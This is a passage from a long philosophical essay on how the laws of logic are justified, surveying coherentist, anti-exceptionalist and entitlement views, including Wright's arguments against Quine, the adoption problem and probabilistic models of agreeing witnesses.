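BonJour objects that revisable standards can't constrain anybody, because a person whose belief violates them can change the standards and keep the belief. Casullo answers that rationalists have the same problem. Suppose two claims seem self-evident to a rationalist, but her principles of coherence imply that she can't accept both. BonJour says she should keep the principles because they are more strongly justified than either claim. But her belief that the principles are more strongly justified is itself an apparent insight, and she could revise that belief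 instead.

Casullo seems to be right, but this shows only that coherentists are no worse off than rationalists. To see how far the holist's reply succeeds, imagine a club that decides everything by majority vote and votes on whether to continue doing so. The motion could fail, so the vote isn't a mere formality. But if it passes, a member who doubted that majorities should decide gains no reason to change her mind.

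The holist can compare a system that allows a few true contradictions with one that allows none, as logicians do when they argue with Priest. The comparison could favor either system, so it can give some support to the law of non-contradiction in its full generality. But it can't support the part of the law that everyone needs, the assumption that accepting one thing ever rules out another, because without that assumption no system could lose. The holist's reply therefore succeeds only for the disputed part of the law.

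The club would be in a stranger position if the motion failed. Its members would have rejected majority voting by a majority vote, and it would be unclear whether the result counted.

### Learning that a theory is in trouble

Wright (2021), in *Making Exceptions*, finds a similar problem in Quine's account. He separates the claim that only success in science can justify a logical principle from the claim that experience could give us good reason to reject any logical principle.

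Against the first, suppose an angler believes that every fish in a certain lake is a trout and that every trout has spots. She works out that the next fish she catches there will have spots, and she catches one without any. On Quine's view, any of the following could be at fault:

- her theory about the fish
- the logic she used to get from the theory to the prediction
- her belief that this catch is the kind of case the prediction was about
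- her observation that the fish has no spots
- her judgement that the prediction follows from the theory by that logic

Wright points out that the last item has to be settled before she has a problem. If the prediction doesn't follow from her theory, a plain fish gives her no reason to change anything. But she may be the first person to derive this prediction, so her judgement that it follows has no record of success. If only a record of success can justify such a judgement, she isn't justified in thinking that her theory conflicts with experience.

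The natural reply is that the angler can test the judgement some other time. An optometrist can't use a patient's answers to find out both whether he sees well and which letters are on the chart, but she can check the chart later. Wright answers that the angler needs the judgement now. The judgement is an instance of a general rule with a long record, but that doesn't help, because the judgement that it is an instance of the rule is also new.

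This is a strong argument. A Quinean could reply that the angler has usually been right about what follows from what, and that this record supports her new judgement. But the angler would then have to judge that her record supports it, and that judgement would need a justification too.

Against the second claim, Wright argues that if the angler blames her logic, the rule she blames becomes "an unreliable witness to its own unreliability". Suppose she blames the step from "every trout has spots" to "this trout has spots". If that step is bad, she had no reason to expect spots. The plain fish then conflicts with nothing, and she has lost her reason for doubting the step.

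Joshua Schechter suggested a way out. Suppose a witness says under oath that he is unreliable. If he is reliable, we can believe him, so he is unreliable. If he is not reliable, he is unreliable by definition. Either way, we can conclude that he is unreliable without trusting him. Perhaps we can reason in the same way about the rule.

Wright replies that something other than the angler's rule could be at fault. If the rule is sound, it follows that the trouble lies elsewhere, for instance in her belief that every trout has spots. It doesn't follow that there is something wrong with the rule, so the first half of the reasoning about Fred has no counterpart in her case.

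Wright's argument protects only some rules. Logicians can rewrite most rules as premises and reason with only modus ponens and universal instantiation, which takes us from a claim about everything to a claim about one thing. Wright thinks some version of each has to survive any revision. He thinks some way of responding to inconsistency has to survive too, since without one nobody would have a reason to revise anything. The surviving versions could be restricted, so they need not include a ban on every contradiction. Wright also says his argument does rationalism "no direct favors". It shows that the justification for some logical judgements doesn't come from scientific success, but not where it does come from.

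### Can anyone take up a new logic?

In 1974 Saul Kripke raised another difficulty for Quine and Putnam, which Romina Padro, who now publishes as Romina Birman, later called the adoption problem. It concerns anyone who, like the man who drew no conclusion about the atom, never infers a claim about one thing from a claim about everything. Such a person can't adopt the rule that allows this inference, and anyone who already makes it doesn't need to.

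Fairbank and Hlobil (2025), in *The Adoption Problem in the Philosophy of Logic*, present the problem as four claims that can't all be true:

1. To adopt a rule rationally, a person who doesn't yet reason by it has to start doing so because she accepts it.
2. To start, she has to infer from the rule to the case in front of her, and then draw the conclusion about that case.
3. With some fundamental rules, the inference from the rule to the case already uses that rule.
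4. People can rationally adopt any rule of logic, including the fundamental ones.

Boghossian and Wright reject the second claim. A tennis player who decides to come to the net after his first serve and stay back after his second can act on this throughout a match without inferring each time what to do. If following a rule always required an inference, and every inference required following a rule, nobody could finish an inference.

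They think there is a better version of the problem, in which Harry has some grasp of "all". He can look at a plate and say correctly that all the biscuits on it are chocolate fingers, but he never goes from a claim about all things of some kind to a claim about one of them. Any statement of the rule he lacks will contain "all" or something equivalent. Harry will understand the word in his usual way, so he can't learn anything new from the statement.

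This bears on Quine's claim about justification. If Harry's understanding of "all" already commits him to the rule, he has a reason to accept it that doesn't depend on science. If it doesn't, he can't use the rule, so he will never see the benefits that were supposed to justify it. Boghossian and Wright think the same is true of other basic logical words, possibly including "not".

The consequences for revising logic are less clear. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) argue that Kripke's regress doesn't arise for all rules, or even for the ones that matter to whether logic can be rationally revised. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, denies that the adoption problem rules out revising logic. This seems right about disputes between actual logicians, since Priest and his critics all know how to apply a general claim to a particular case.

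Birman (2023), in *The Adoption Problem and the Epistemology of Logic*, argues that the adoption problem matters well beyond Quine and Putnam because it raises the question of whether logical principles play a fundamental role in reasoning at all. This should also worry foundationalists because, as Boghossian objected to BonJour, people can't use an insight that a rule is valid without already reasoning by much the same rule.

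### Choosing a logic as we choose a theory

Many philosophers still think Quine was right about the general method, and Wright suspects they are close to a majority. This view is called anti-exceptionalism, and Ole Hjortland's 2017 statement of it begins "Logic isn't special." Priest holds a version on which we find the best theory of reasoning and then bring our practice into line with it. On such a view, a logic is better if it is simpler and stronger, explains more, and fits better with what we have reason to believe, so logicians don't need a faculty that detects true laws one at a time.

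Carlson (2022), in *Anti-Exceptionalism and the Justification of Basic Logical Principles*, defends the view against a foundationalist objection. Logicians justify most principles by proving them from others, but they can't prove them all. Some principles must therefore be basic, and it seems that only something like insight could justify those.

Carlson thinks the objection confuses two meanings of "basic". A principle is basic *in a system* if people use it in the system's proofs without proving it. It is basic *for a believer* if something such as rational insight justifies it directly. These needn't be the same principles. The inference from "if A then B" and "if B then C" to "if A then C" seems about as obvious as modus ponens, but logicians prove it in many systems. Set theorists assume without proof that there is an infinite set, though this claim needs further justification. Carlson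 concludes that we accept the starting points of a system at least partly because of what we can prove with them.

A foundationalist could say that insight justifies a small core of logic, and that we accept the other principles because we need them. Carlson replies that the core's special status would then be irrelevant to the original problem, because if usefulness to the system is good enough for the other starting points, nothing very bad would follow if the core had no direct justification.

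One of Carlson's examples is the axiom that led to Russell's contradiction. Frege kept it, although it was less self-evident than his other axioms, because he saw no other way to derive arithmetic from logic. This fits Carlson's account of why people accept starting points. But the contradiction also shows the risk of accepting an axiom with weak intuitive support because a system needs it. Carlson could fairly answer that the same method later led logicians to replace the axiom.

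The method also needs a reason to think that the best system is likely to be true. BonJour asks what that reason could be, since accepting an a priori reason would mean giving up empiricism, and an empirical reason would depend on the standards in question. Casullo points out that the coherentist can borrow BonJour's own defence of rational insight. The coherentist can say that belonging to such a system is already an excellent reason to believe something, and that anyone who asks for a further reason is begging the question.

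This makes the two sides equal, which doesn't help much in choosing between them. The method also doesn't settle which logic is correct. Timothy Williamson uses it to defend traditional logic, and Priest uses it to defend true contradictions. They disagree about how much weight to give simplicity and naive comprehension. Fairbank and Hlobil also mention the worry that nobody can work out which logic is best without already using one.

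### What agreement adds

Coherentists might hope that intuitions can support one another even if none of them counts for much alone. In 1946 C. I. Lewis compared beliefs that fit together to witnesses who aren't very reliable but independently tell the same story. They could have told so many different false stories that their agreement would be very unlikely unless the story was true.

Suppose that a claim in set theory has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and that 60 per cent of people find such a claim obvious when it is true and 40 per cent when it is false. The odds that the claim is true start at 1 to 9, and each independent intuition in its favour multiplies them by 1.5. If ten people independently find the claim obvious, the odds become about 57.7 to 9, or a chance of about 86.5 per cent.

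But if people find the claim obvious equally often whether it is true or false, each intuition multiplies the odds by 1, and the chance stays at 10 per cent however many people agree. And if the ten intuitions have a single cause, such as the same textbook, so that when one person has the intuition they all do, together they count as one intuition.

| Intuitions in favour | Independent, 1.5 times likelier if true | Independent, equally likely either way | One shared cause, 1.5 times likelier if true |
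|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 10% | 14.3% |

Lewis thought that agreement couldn't produce any credibility unless the individual reports already had some. In 1985 BonJour denied this, arguing that independence was enough. Michael Huemer argued against him in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. The proof assumes that each report depends only on whether the claim is true and not on the other reports, and that no report taken alone changes the claim's probability. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1, as in the third column of the table, so together they leave the odds unchanged. Coherence can therefore amplify credibility only if the individual reports already have some.

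The proof depends on a strict notion of independence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that BonJour's claim is possible under Lewis's own weaker one. For example, suppose that one of ten men committed a crime, that each is equally likely to have done it, and that there are two witnesses. There is a 10 per cent chance that both tell the truth and a 90 per cent chance that both are liars, in which case each names an innocent man at random. If one witness names John, the chance that he did it stays at 10 per cent, because the witness is as likely to name him if he is innocent (90 per cent times one in nine) as if he is guilty (10 per cent). But if both name John, the chance that he did it rises to 50 per cent, because two liars would rarely pick the same man.

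Agreement can sometimes turn reports that are worthless alone into good evidence. But this works because the witnesses might both be truthful, and because liars with nine men to choose from are unlikely to name the same one. Intuitions about logic are usually answers to yes-or-no questions, so people who are wrong can easily agree. Most logicians who accepted naive comprehension in 1895 had presumably made the same mistake for the same reason, so their agreement was little better evidence than one person's opinion.

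Even when reports are independent and somewhat credible, greater coherence doesn't always make a set of claims more likely to be true. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found pairs of sets in which one is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable and the other is more probable if they are more reliable. So whichever set we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true at some level of reliability. Some philosophers reject the assumptions behind this result, and computer simulations suggest that on the usual measures more coherent sets are more probable in most cases. But a coherentist who relies on agreement between intuitions still needs some reason to think that each is connected with the truth and that they don't all have the same cause, and foundationalists were trying to answer the same questions.

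### Sosa's two grades of knowledge

Ernest Sosa combines coherentism with reliabilism. He distinguishes animal knowledge, which is true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of one's sources as reliable. A child can have animal knowledge that two and two are four. A logician who also has a worked-out account of when her intuitions are reliable, and why they fail for some sets, may know this reflectively.

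This seems to partly satisfy both sides. The child needs no principle about intuitions, so the regress stops. The logician's trust isn't arbitrary, because she has a principle that belongs to a coherent system. Sosa's account also meets Stewart Cohen's requirement that a source gives people knowledge only if they know it is reliable, as long as the requirement is about reflective knowledge.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen and James Van Cleve both object that knowledge of reliability remains as easy to get as before. If Roxanne's unchecked fuel gauge is in fact reliable, her reasoning gives her animal knowledge that it is. This conclusion fits perfectly with her other beliefs about the gauge and the tank. If that fit makes her beliefs coherent enough, she now has reflective knowledge too.

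Van Cleve makes the same point about pure coherentism. A foundationalist who accepts Roxanne's reasoning says that she first knows the readings are right and then learns from them that the gauge is reliable. A coherentist says that Roxanne comes to know both at once, when her beliefs fit together well enough, but she goes through exactly the same steps on both accounts.

Sosa could require a richer view than Roxanne's, including some idea of how fuel gauges work and what makes them stick. This would exclude Roxanne, and it would be reasonable to ask a logician for a similar account of her intuitions. But the logician would have to rely on intuition to judge whether her account was good. If her intuitions were unreliable, the account might fit together just as well.

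## Warrant that needs no evidence

The replies so far are attempts to find something that makes the laws of logic, or our intuitions about them, likely to be true. Some philosophers think we don't need this because we have an entitlement to basic logic, meaning a right to rely on it without evidence. On this view, the chain of reasons ends at unproved propositions that need no support from intuition.

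### Hinges

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested something like this in his last notebooks, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He noticed that whenever people test one thing, they leave others untested. Historians investigate what Napoleon did without asking whether every document that mentions him was forged or every witness was seeing things. Someone doing a sum doesn't wonder whether the figures on the paper are changing by themselves. Wittgenstein compared the untested propositions to hinges: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put."

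Wittgenstein thought that we can neither justify nor know these hinge propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he may have taken them to be neither true nor false. This is hard to accept, since "our senses are reliable" and "nothing is both so and not so" each seem to be either true or false.

In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright treats hinges as ordinary propositions with a special role. Anyone who doubts a hinge has to doubt a whole class of investigations. For example, Russell imagined that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who seem to remember a past. Someone who took this seriously could reasonably believe hardly anything on the strength of memory. According to Wright, an investigation also depends on the soundness of its rules of inference.

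### Wright's two conditions

Wright had set out his theory a decade earlier in his half of a symposium, *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004). Suppose he counts the books on a shelf and gets 26. This is a good reason to believe that there are 26 only if he counted properly, his memory worked throughout, and no books appeared or vanished when he wasn't looking. He hasn't checked any of this. If he had his eyes tested, he would still have to trust them to read the optician's report.

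A sceptic may conclude that he has no good reason to believe there are 26 books. Wright replies that the sceptic has shown only that nobody can get *evidence* for every presupposition. Relying on a presupposition without evidence is unreasonable only if nothing but evidence can make it reasonable.

A presupposition of an inquiry, for Wright, is something a person couldn't doubt without doubting the inquiry itself. He proposes that she is entitled to trust it if:

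1. She has no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue.
2. Any attempt to justify it would involve further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

The inquiry must also be worth the risk, so that she may gain by carrying it out and will lose nothing if it fails.

The law of non-contradiction seems to meet both conditions. Counting books would have little point if there could be 26 and also not be 26. Most people know of no sufficient reason to think the law untrue, and any argument for it would rely on the law or on something no more secure.

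This gives the foundationalist an answer to the last part of premise 4, that anyone who defends logic with other evidence has to use that logic. Wright can agree, and on his account this is part of what entitles her to rely on logic without defending it. She hasn't earned her stopping point, but it isn't arbitrary, because most propositions fail one of the conditions for entitlement.

Wright's example of a failure is a man who rolls dice to predict race winners at Newmarket. He can't claim an entitlement to trust the dice, because we could easily discredit his method by comparing his predictions with the results, which relies on things that are more secure. The gambler who is sure that red is next fails for the same reason. So the conditions separate his intuition from the law of non-contradiction without referring to how either of them feels. They do this for children too, because Wright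 doesn't think people have to work out that they have an entitlement before they can have it. Otherwise only a few philosophers would benefit.

Naive comprehension is harder to classify. A logician in 1895 had no reason to disbelieve it, and her work on sets may have presupposed it. But Wright says that anything we can discredit fails the second condition, and Russell discredited naive comprehension, so by this test she was never entitled to it. This verdict assumes that the logic Russell used was more secure than the principle he refuted. Wright says that if the two sides of such a conflict were equally secure, we would have to suspend judgement, but his conditions provide no way to find out which side is more secure.

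### Does anybody know the laws of logic?

Wright makes the more radical proposal that we may not *know* that the basic principles of logic are valid. He doesn't deny that people know how to reason. A child can draw the right conclusions without having any opinion about rules. But he questions whether anybody also knows, for instance, that *modus ponens* is valid, and he rejects the possible ways of finding this out one by one.

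He thinks we can't learn it from the success of science, for the reason he gave against Quine, or from a circular proof. To conclude that the rule works for any "P" and "Q", a person has to consider whether each step would be good whatever "P" and "Q" were, which already raises the question of whether the rules she is using are valid. We don't make the rule valid by stipulating what "if" means either, because we were reasoning with "if" long before we saw the rule stated.

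Wright admits that he can't refute the claim that intuition gives us a special sensitivity to logical truths, but he sees little evidence for it. Nearly everyone agrees about simple inferences, but people might come to agree almost as widely about what is funny, and this wouldn't show that they were detecting facts about comedy. We know that bats detect objects by echoes because we can check in other ways that the objects are where the bats locate them, but we have no separate list of logical truths with which to compare our intuitions.

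Wright has another explanation of why a rule of logic can seem obvious. Imagine a chess player who learned by playing and has never read the rules. When she first reads how the bishop moves, it strikes her as obviously correct, because it describes how she and everyone else plays. Someone who reads a statement of *modus ponens* for the first time may likewise be recognising how people reason. But a statement of how the bishop moves is correct just by describing the accepted way of playing, whereas an accepted way of reasoning could be invalid.

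Wright's last argument concerns the question "Why do you think so?" If a woman believes that there is a cup on the table because she sees one, she can only answer that this is how it looks. She can say more if we ask why she believes that when some premises lead to a contradiction and all but one of them are true, the remaining one is not true. She can answer that if all the premises were true, everything that followed from them would be true as well, and a contradiction can't be true. Wright concludes that we are convinced by informal, circular reasoning like this, not by intuition.

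This argument is less persuasive about the laws foundationalists care about most. If we asked her why everything is identical to itself, she would probably ask what else it could be identical to. Even people who can give an argument may have thought of it only after the principle struck them as true. The example of the chess player is more troubling. A foundationalist needs some reason to think that a law seems true to us because it is true, and not because we are used to reasoning with it.

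If Wright is right, nobody has the knowledge that foundationalists have been trying to explain. He allows that there may still be facts about what follows from what, which logicians try to get right. But if nobody knows these facts, logicians' beliefs about them seem to be "congenial guesses", and Wright uses entitlement to avoid that result. He thinks it is rational to hold these beliefs because we can't reflect on anything without them, we have no reason to doubt them, and no inquiry could confirm them.

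### Practices, projects and trust

Alston gave a more openly practical defence in 1993. He argued that we can't investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, and that we can't just stop believing things. We also have no reason to exchange our present practices for new ones, since we couldn't defend the new ones without circularity either. He concluded that it is sensible to keep using "practices we could abandon or replace only with extreme difficulty if at all", and to treat them as reliable. In 2005 he gave up this argument for a simpler view inspired by Wittgenstein.

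One problem with the argument is that bad practices can be deeply rooted too. If everyone in a town had consulted a fortune-teller since childhood, they might find it extremely hard to stop.

Enoch and Schechter, in *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, ask for more than habit. They borrow a story from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach about a blind man lost in the mountains, who finds a path with his stick. He has no idea whether it leads to safety or over a precipice. He follows it anyway, because if he can get out at all, it is by feeling his way along the path. Enoch and Schechter think that we are in a similar position with our most basic ways of forming beliefs. On their account, someone who has no defeater is justified in using such a method if reason requires her to pursue some project and:

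- she can succeed in the project by using the method, and
- she can't succeed in it if the method doesn't work.

One such project is planning for the future. A woman who plans to take an umbrella if it rains has to conclude by *modus ponens*, when it does rain, that she should take the umbrella. If *modus ponens* were unreliable, her plans would keep going wrong. Planning doesn't require the rule that leads from "if it rained, the grass is wet" and "the grass is wet" to "it rained". This improves on Alston's argument, because reason doesn't require a practice just because it is hard to give up. A gambler may find it very hard to give up roulette, for example.

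Neither account gives intuition a large role. García-Arnaldos keeps a role for it, but she thinks intuiting is something we do, not something that happens to us. Suppose a man reasons that if he has flu, he has an infectious disease, and that he has flu, so he has an infectious disease. He grasps how the conclusion follows by relating the parts of the inference to one another. She thinks this act depends on rational trust in the rule of inference, so the intuition can't justify his use of the rule. He is first entitled to use the rule, and may later get a justification for believing that it is valid.

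This avoids an objection she takes from Wright, who doubts that an intuition about one inference could show that *every* inference of the same form is good. But since the trust now comes before the intuition, her view needs an independent reason to call that trust rational, and she relies on entitlement for it.

### Whether it is more than sensible

Robinson Crusoe is starving, and the only food on his island is fruit he doesn't recognise. If it is edible, eating it will save him. If it is poisonous, he will be no worse off, because he would have starved anyway. Wright uses this example to show that it can be rational to act on an assumption without evidence. But Crusoe's reasoning doesn't make the fruit any more likely to be edible. Likewise, our need for logic doesn't seem to make its laws more likely to be true.

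According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard objects that Wright seems to show only that it is *practically* rational to assume that our sources of belief are reliable. A sceptic could agree, because she was asking whether the beliefs from those sources are justified.

Wright sees that acting on an assumption isn't enough. Crusoe can eat the fruit while seriously doubting that it is safe, but nobody can reasonably believe that it is snowing because she sees snow while remaining undecided about whether her eyes are working. So he describes entitlement as a right to *trust*, an attitude that excludes doubt. This seems to be the right attitude, but it is so much like belief that it is natural to want a reason for it that bears on whether the proposition is true. Wright doesn't offer one. He concedes that we have no evidence for what we trust, and calls his answer to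 the sceptic "damage limitation".

Wright argues that even if we merely trust the foundations, we don't merely trust everything we build on them. A person can still know that there are 26 books on the shelf, but she can't know that she knows it, since that depends on presuppositions for which she has no evidence. In the same way, a mathematician could know a theorem that she proved by *modus ponens*, even if she only trusted the rule. This would preserve most of what foundationalists want from the foundations. But whether she knows the theorem depends on whether the rule is valid, which entitlement doesn't settle.

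Enoch and Schechter don't want their account to be merely practical either. They point out that being paid to believe something doesn't justify the belief in the sense that interests them, which has to do with being a responsible believer. Someone who uses *modus ponens* because nothing else could work doesn't seem irresponsible. But they deliberately include projects that don't aim at truth, such as deciding what to do, so their account doesn't supply the reason BonJour once demanded for thinking that beliefs meeting the standard are likely to be true.

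A rule of inference also differs from a logical law. Schechter and Enoch treat *modus ponens* as a way of forming beliefs, not as the claim that "Q" follows from "P" and "if P then Q". So even if we are justified in never accepting both a statement and its denial, we may need something more to justify the belief that no statement and its denial are both true.

### Rival starting points

Wright worries that entitlement may permit too much. He asks what could prevent others from claiming an entitlement to wood spirits, ectoplasm and gods if people may accept a material world without evidence because they need some conception of what the world contains. A guru's followers could make a similar claim about what strikes them in meditation, as long as the guru said nothing they could check. They would know of no reason to think that meditation misleads them, and any test of it would rely on more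 meditation.

The accounts do better against someone who thinks that every statement is both true and false. He couldn't learn anything by counting books, since finding 26 wouldn't rule out there being only 12. Planning would be useless to him too, because concluding that he should take an umbrella wouldn't rule out leaving it at home. His view would make every inquiry pointless, so no inquiry could entitle him to it.

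But Graham Priest can count books and carry umbrellas, even though his theory of sets presupposes that some contradictions are true. He would say that he has no sufficient reason to believe otherwise, and that his critics' arguments rest on principles no more secure than his own. He would also say that "This sentence is false" gives us sufficient reason to think the law of non-contradiction has exceptions, and that the traditional logician therefore fails Wright's first condition. She would say that he fails it. To apply the conditions, each has to decide which reasons are sufficient, and they disagree about that because they disagree about logic.

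Enoch and Schechter's conditions may justify both the traditional logician and Priest. Both can work out by elimination where their keys are, she by a rule that she thinks has no exceptions, and he by a version that he restricts to cases without true contradictions. The conditions require that if any method works, the method in question does, but not that every other method would fail. Both versions seem to meet this requirement for finding keys and making plans, though at most one of the two logicians can be right about whether the rule has exceptions.

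García-Arnaldos discusses a less exotic dispute, over whether "P" follows from "not not P". Classical logicians find it obvious that it does, while logicians who follow Brouwer find it obvious that it doesn't. She reports Concha Martínez-Vidal's objection that Bealer's theory can't determine which side has the correct concept of negation, perhaps because no single concept is correct. Once each side has adopted its own rules, they can agree about what follows in either system. If so, both can trust their own rules without either being wrong. But this works only if the two sides mean different things by "not". A foundationalist who thinks the law of non-contradiction is true of everything can't treat Priest's denial as just another system, and her entitlement to the law doesn't give her a reason to think he is the one who is mistaken.
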